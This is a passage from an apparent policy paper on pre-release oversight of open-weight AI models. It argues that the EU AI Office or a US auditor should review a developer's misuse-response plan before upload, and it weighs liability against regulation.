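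In Europe the AI Office is the natural second checker, since the Code already requires signatories to give it their risk reports by the time they put a model on the market. The Code allows companies acting in good faith to send the full report up to 15 business days late, with an interim report in the meantime. That delay is reasonable for a closed model, which the company can still change after release, but it is too long for open weights. Under the earlier assumptions, Model X would get about 260,000 downloads in the first 21 days, or 65% of the expected total. So the AI Office would need to see the response plan before the upload.

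In the United States, the government's AI testing centre has the most relevant expertise but little money. Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports but does not approve plans. An independent auditor could attend the rehearsal and send its findings to either body. The Code already expects companies to arrange internal checks of their risk management and, where appropriate, external ones, so auditing the rehearsal would extend an existing practice.

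Lawmakers could also make developers liable for harm after a careless release, leaving enforcement to the courts. Seger and colleagues consider liability more flexible and generally less onerous than regulation. But they point out that it provides no enforcement before release, and that victims may struggle to prove causation when a malicious third party has used the model. Because harm from open weights almost always involves a third party, a check before release is more useful.

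If the check finds that the duty officer doesn't answer the test message, or that the hub's contact has left, the company should postpone the upload until someone fixes the problem. This would usually delay the release by a few days.
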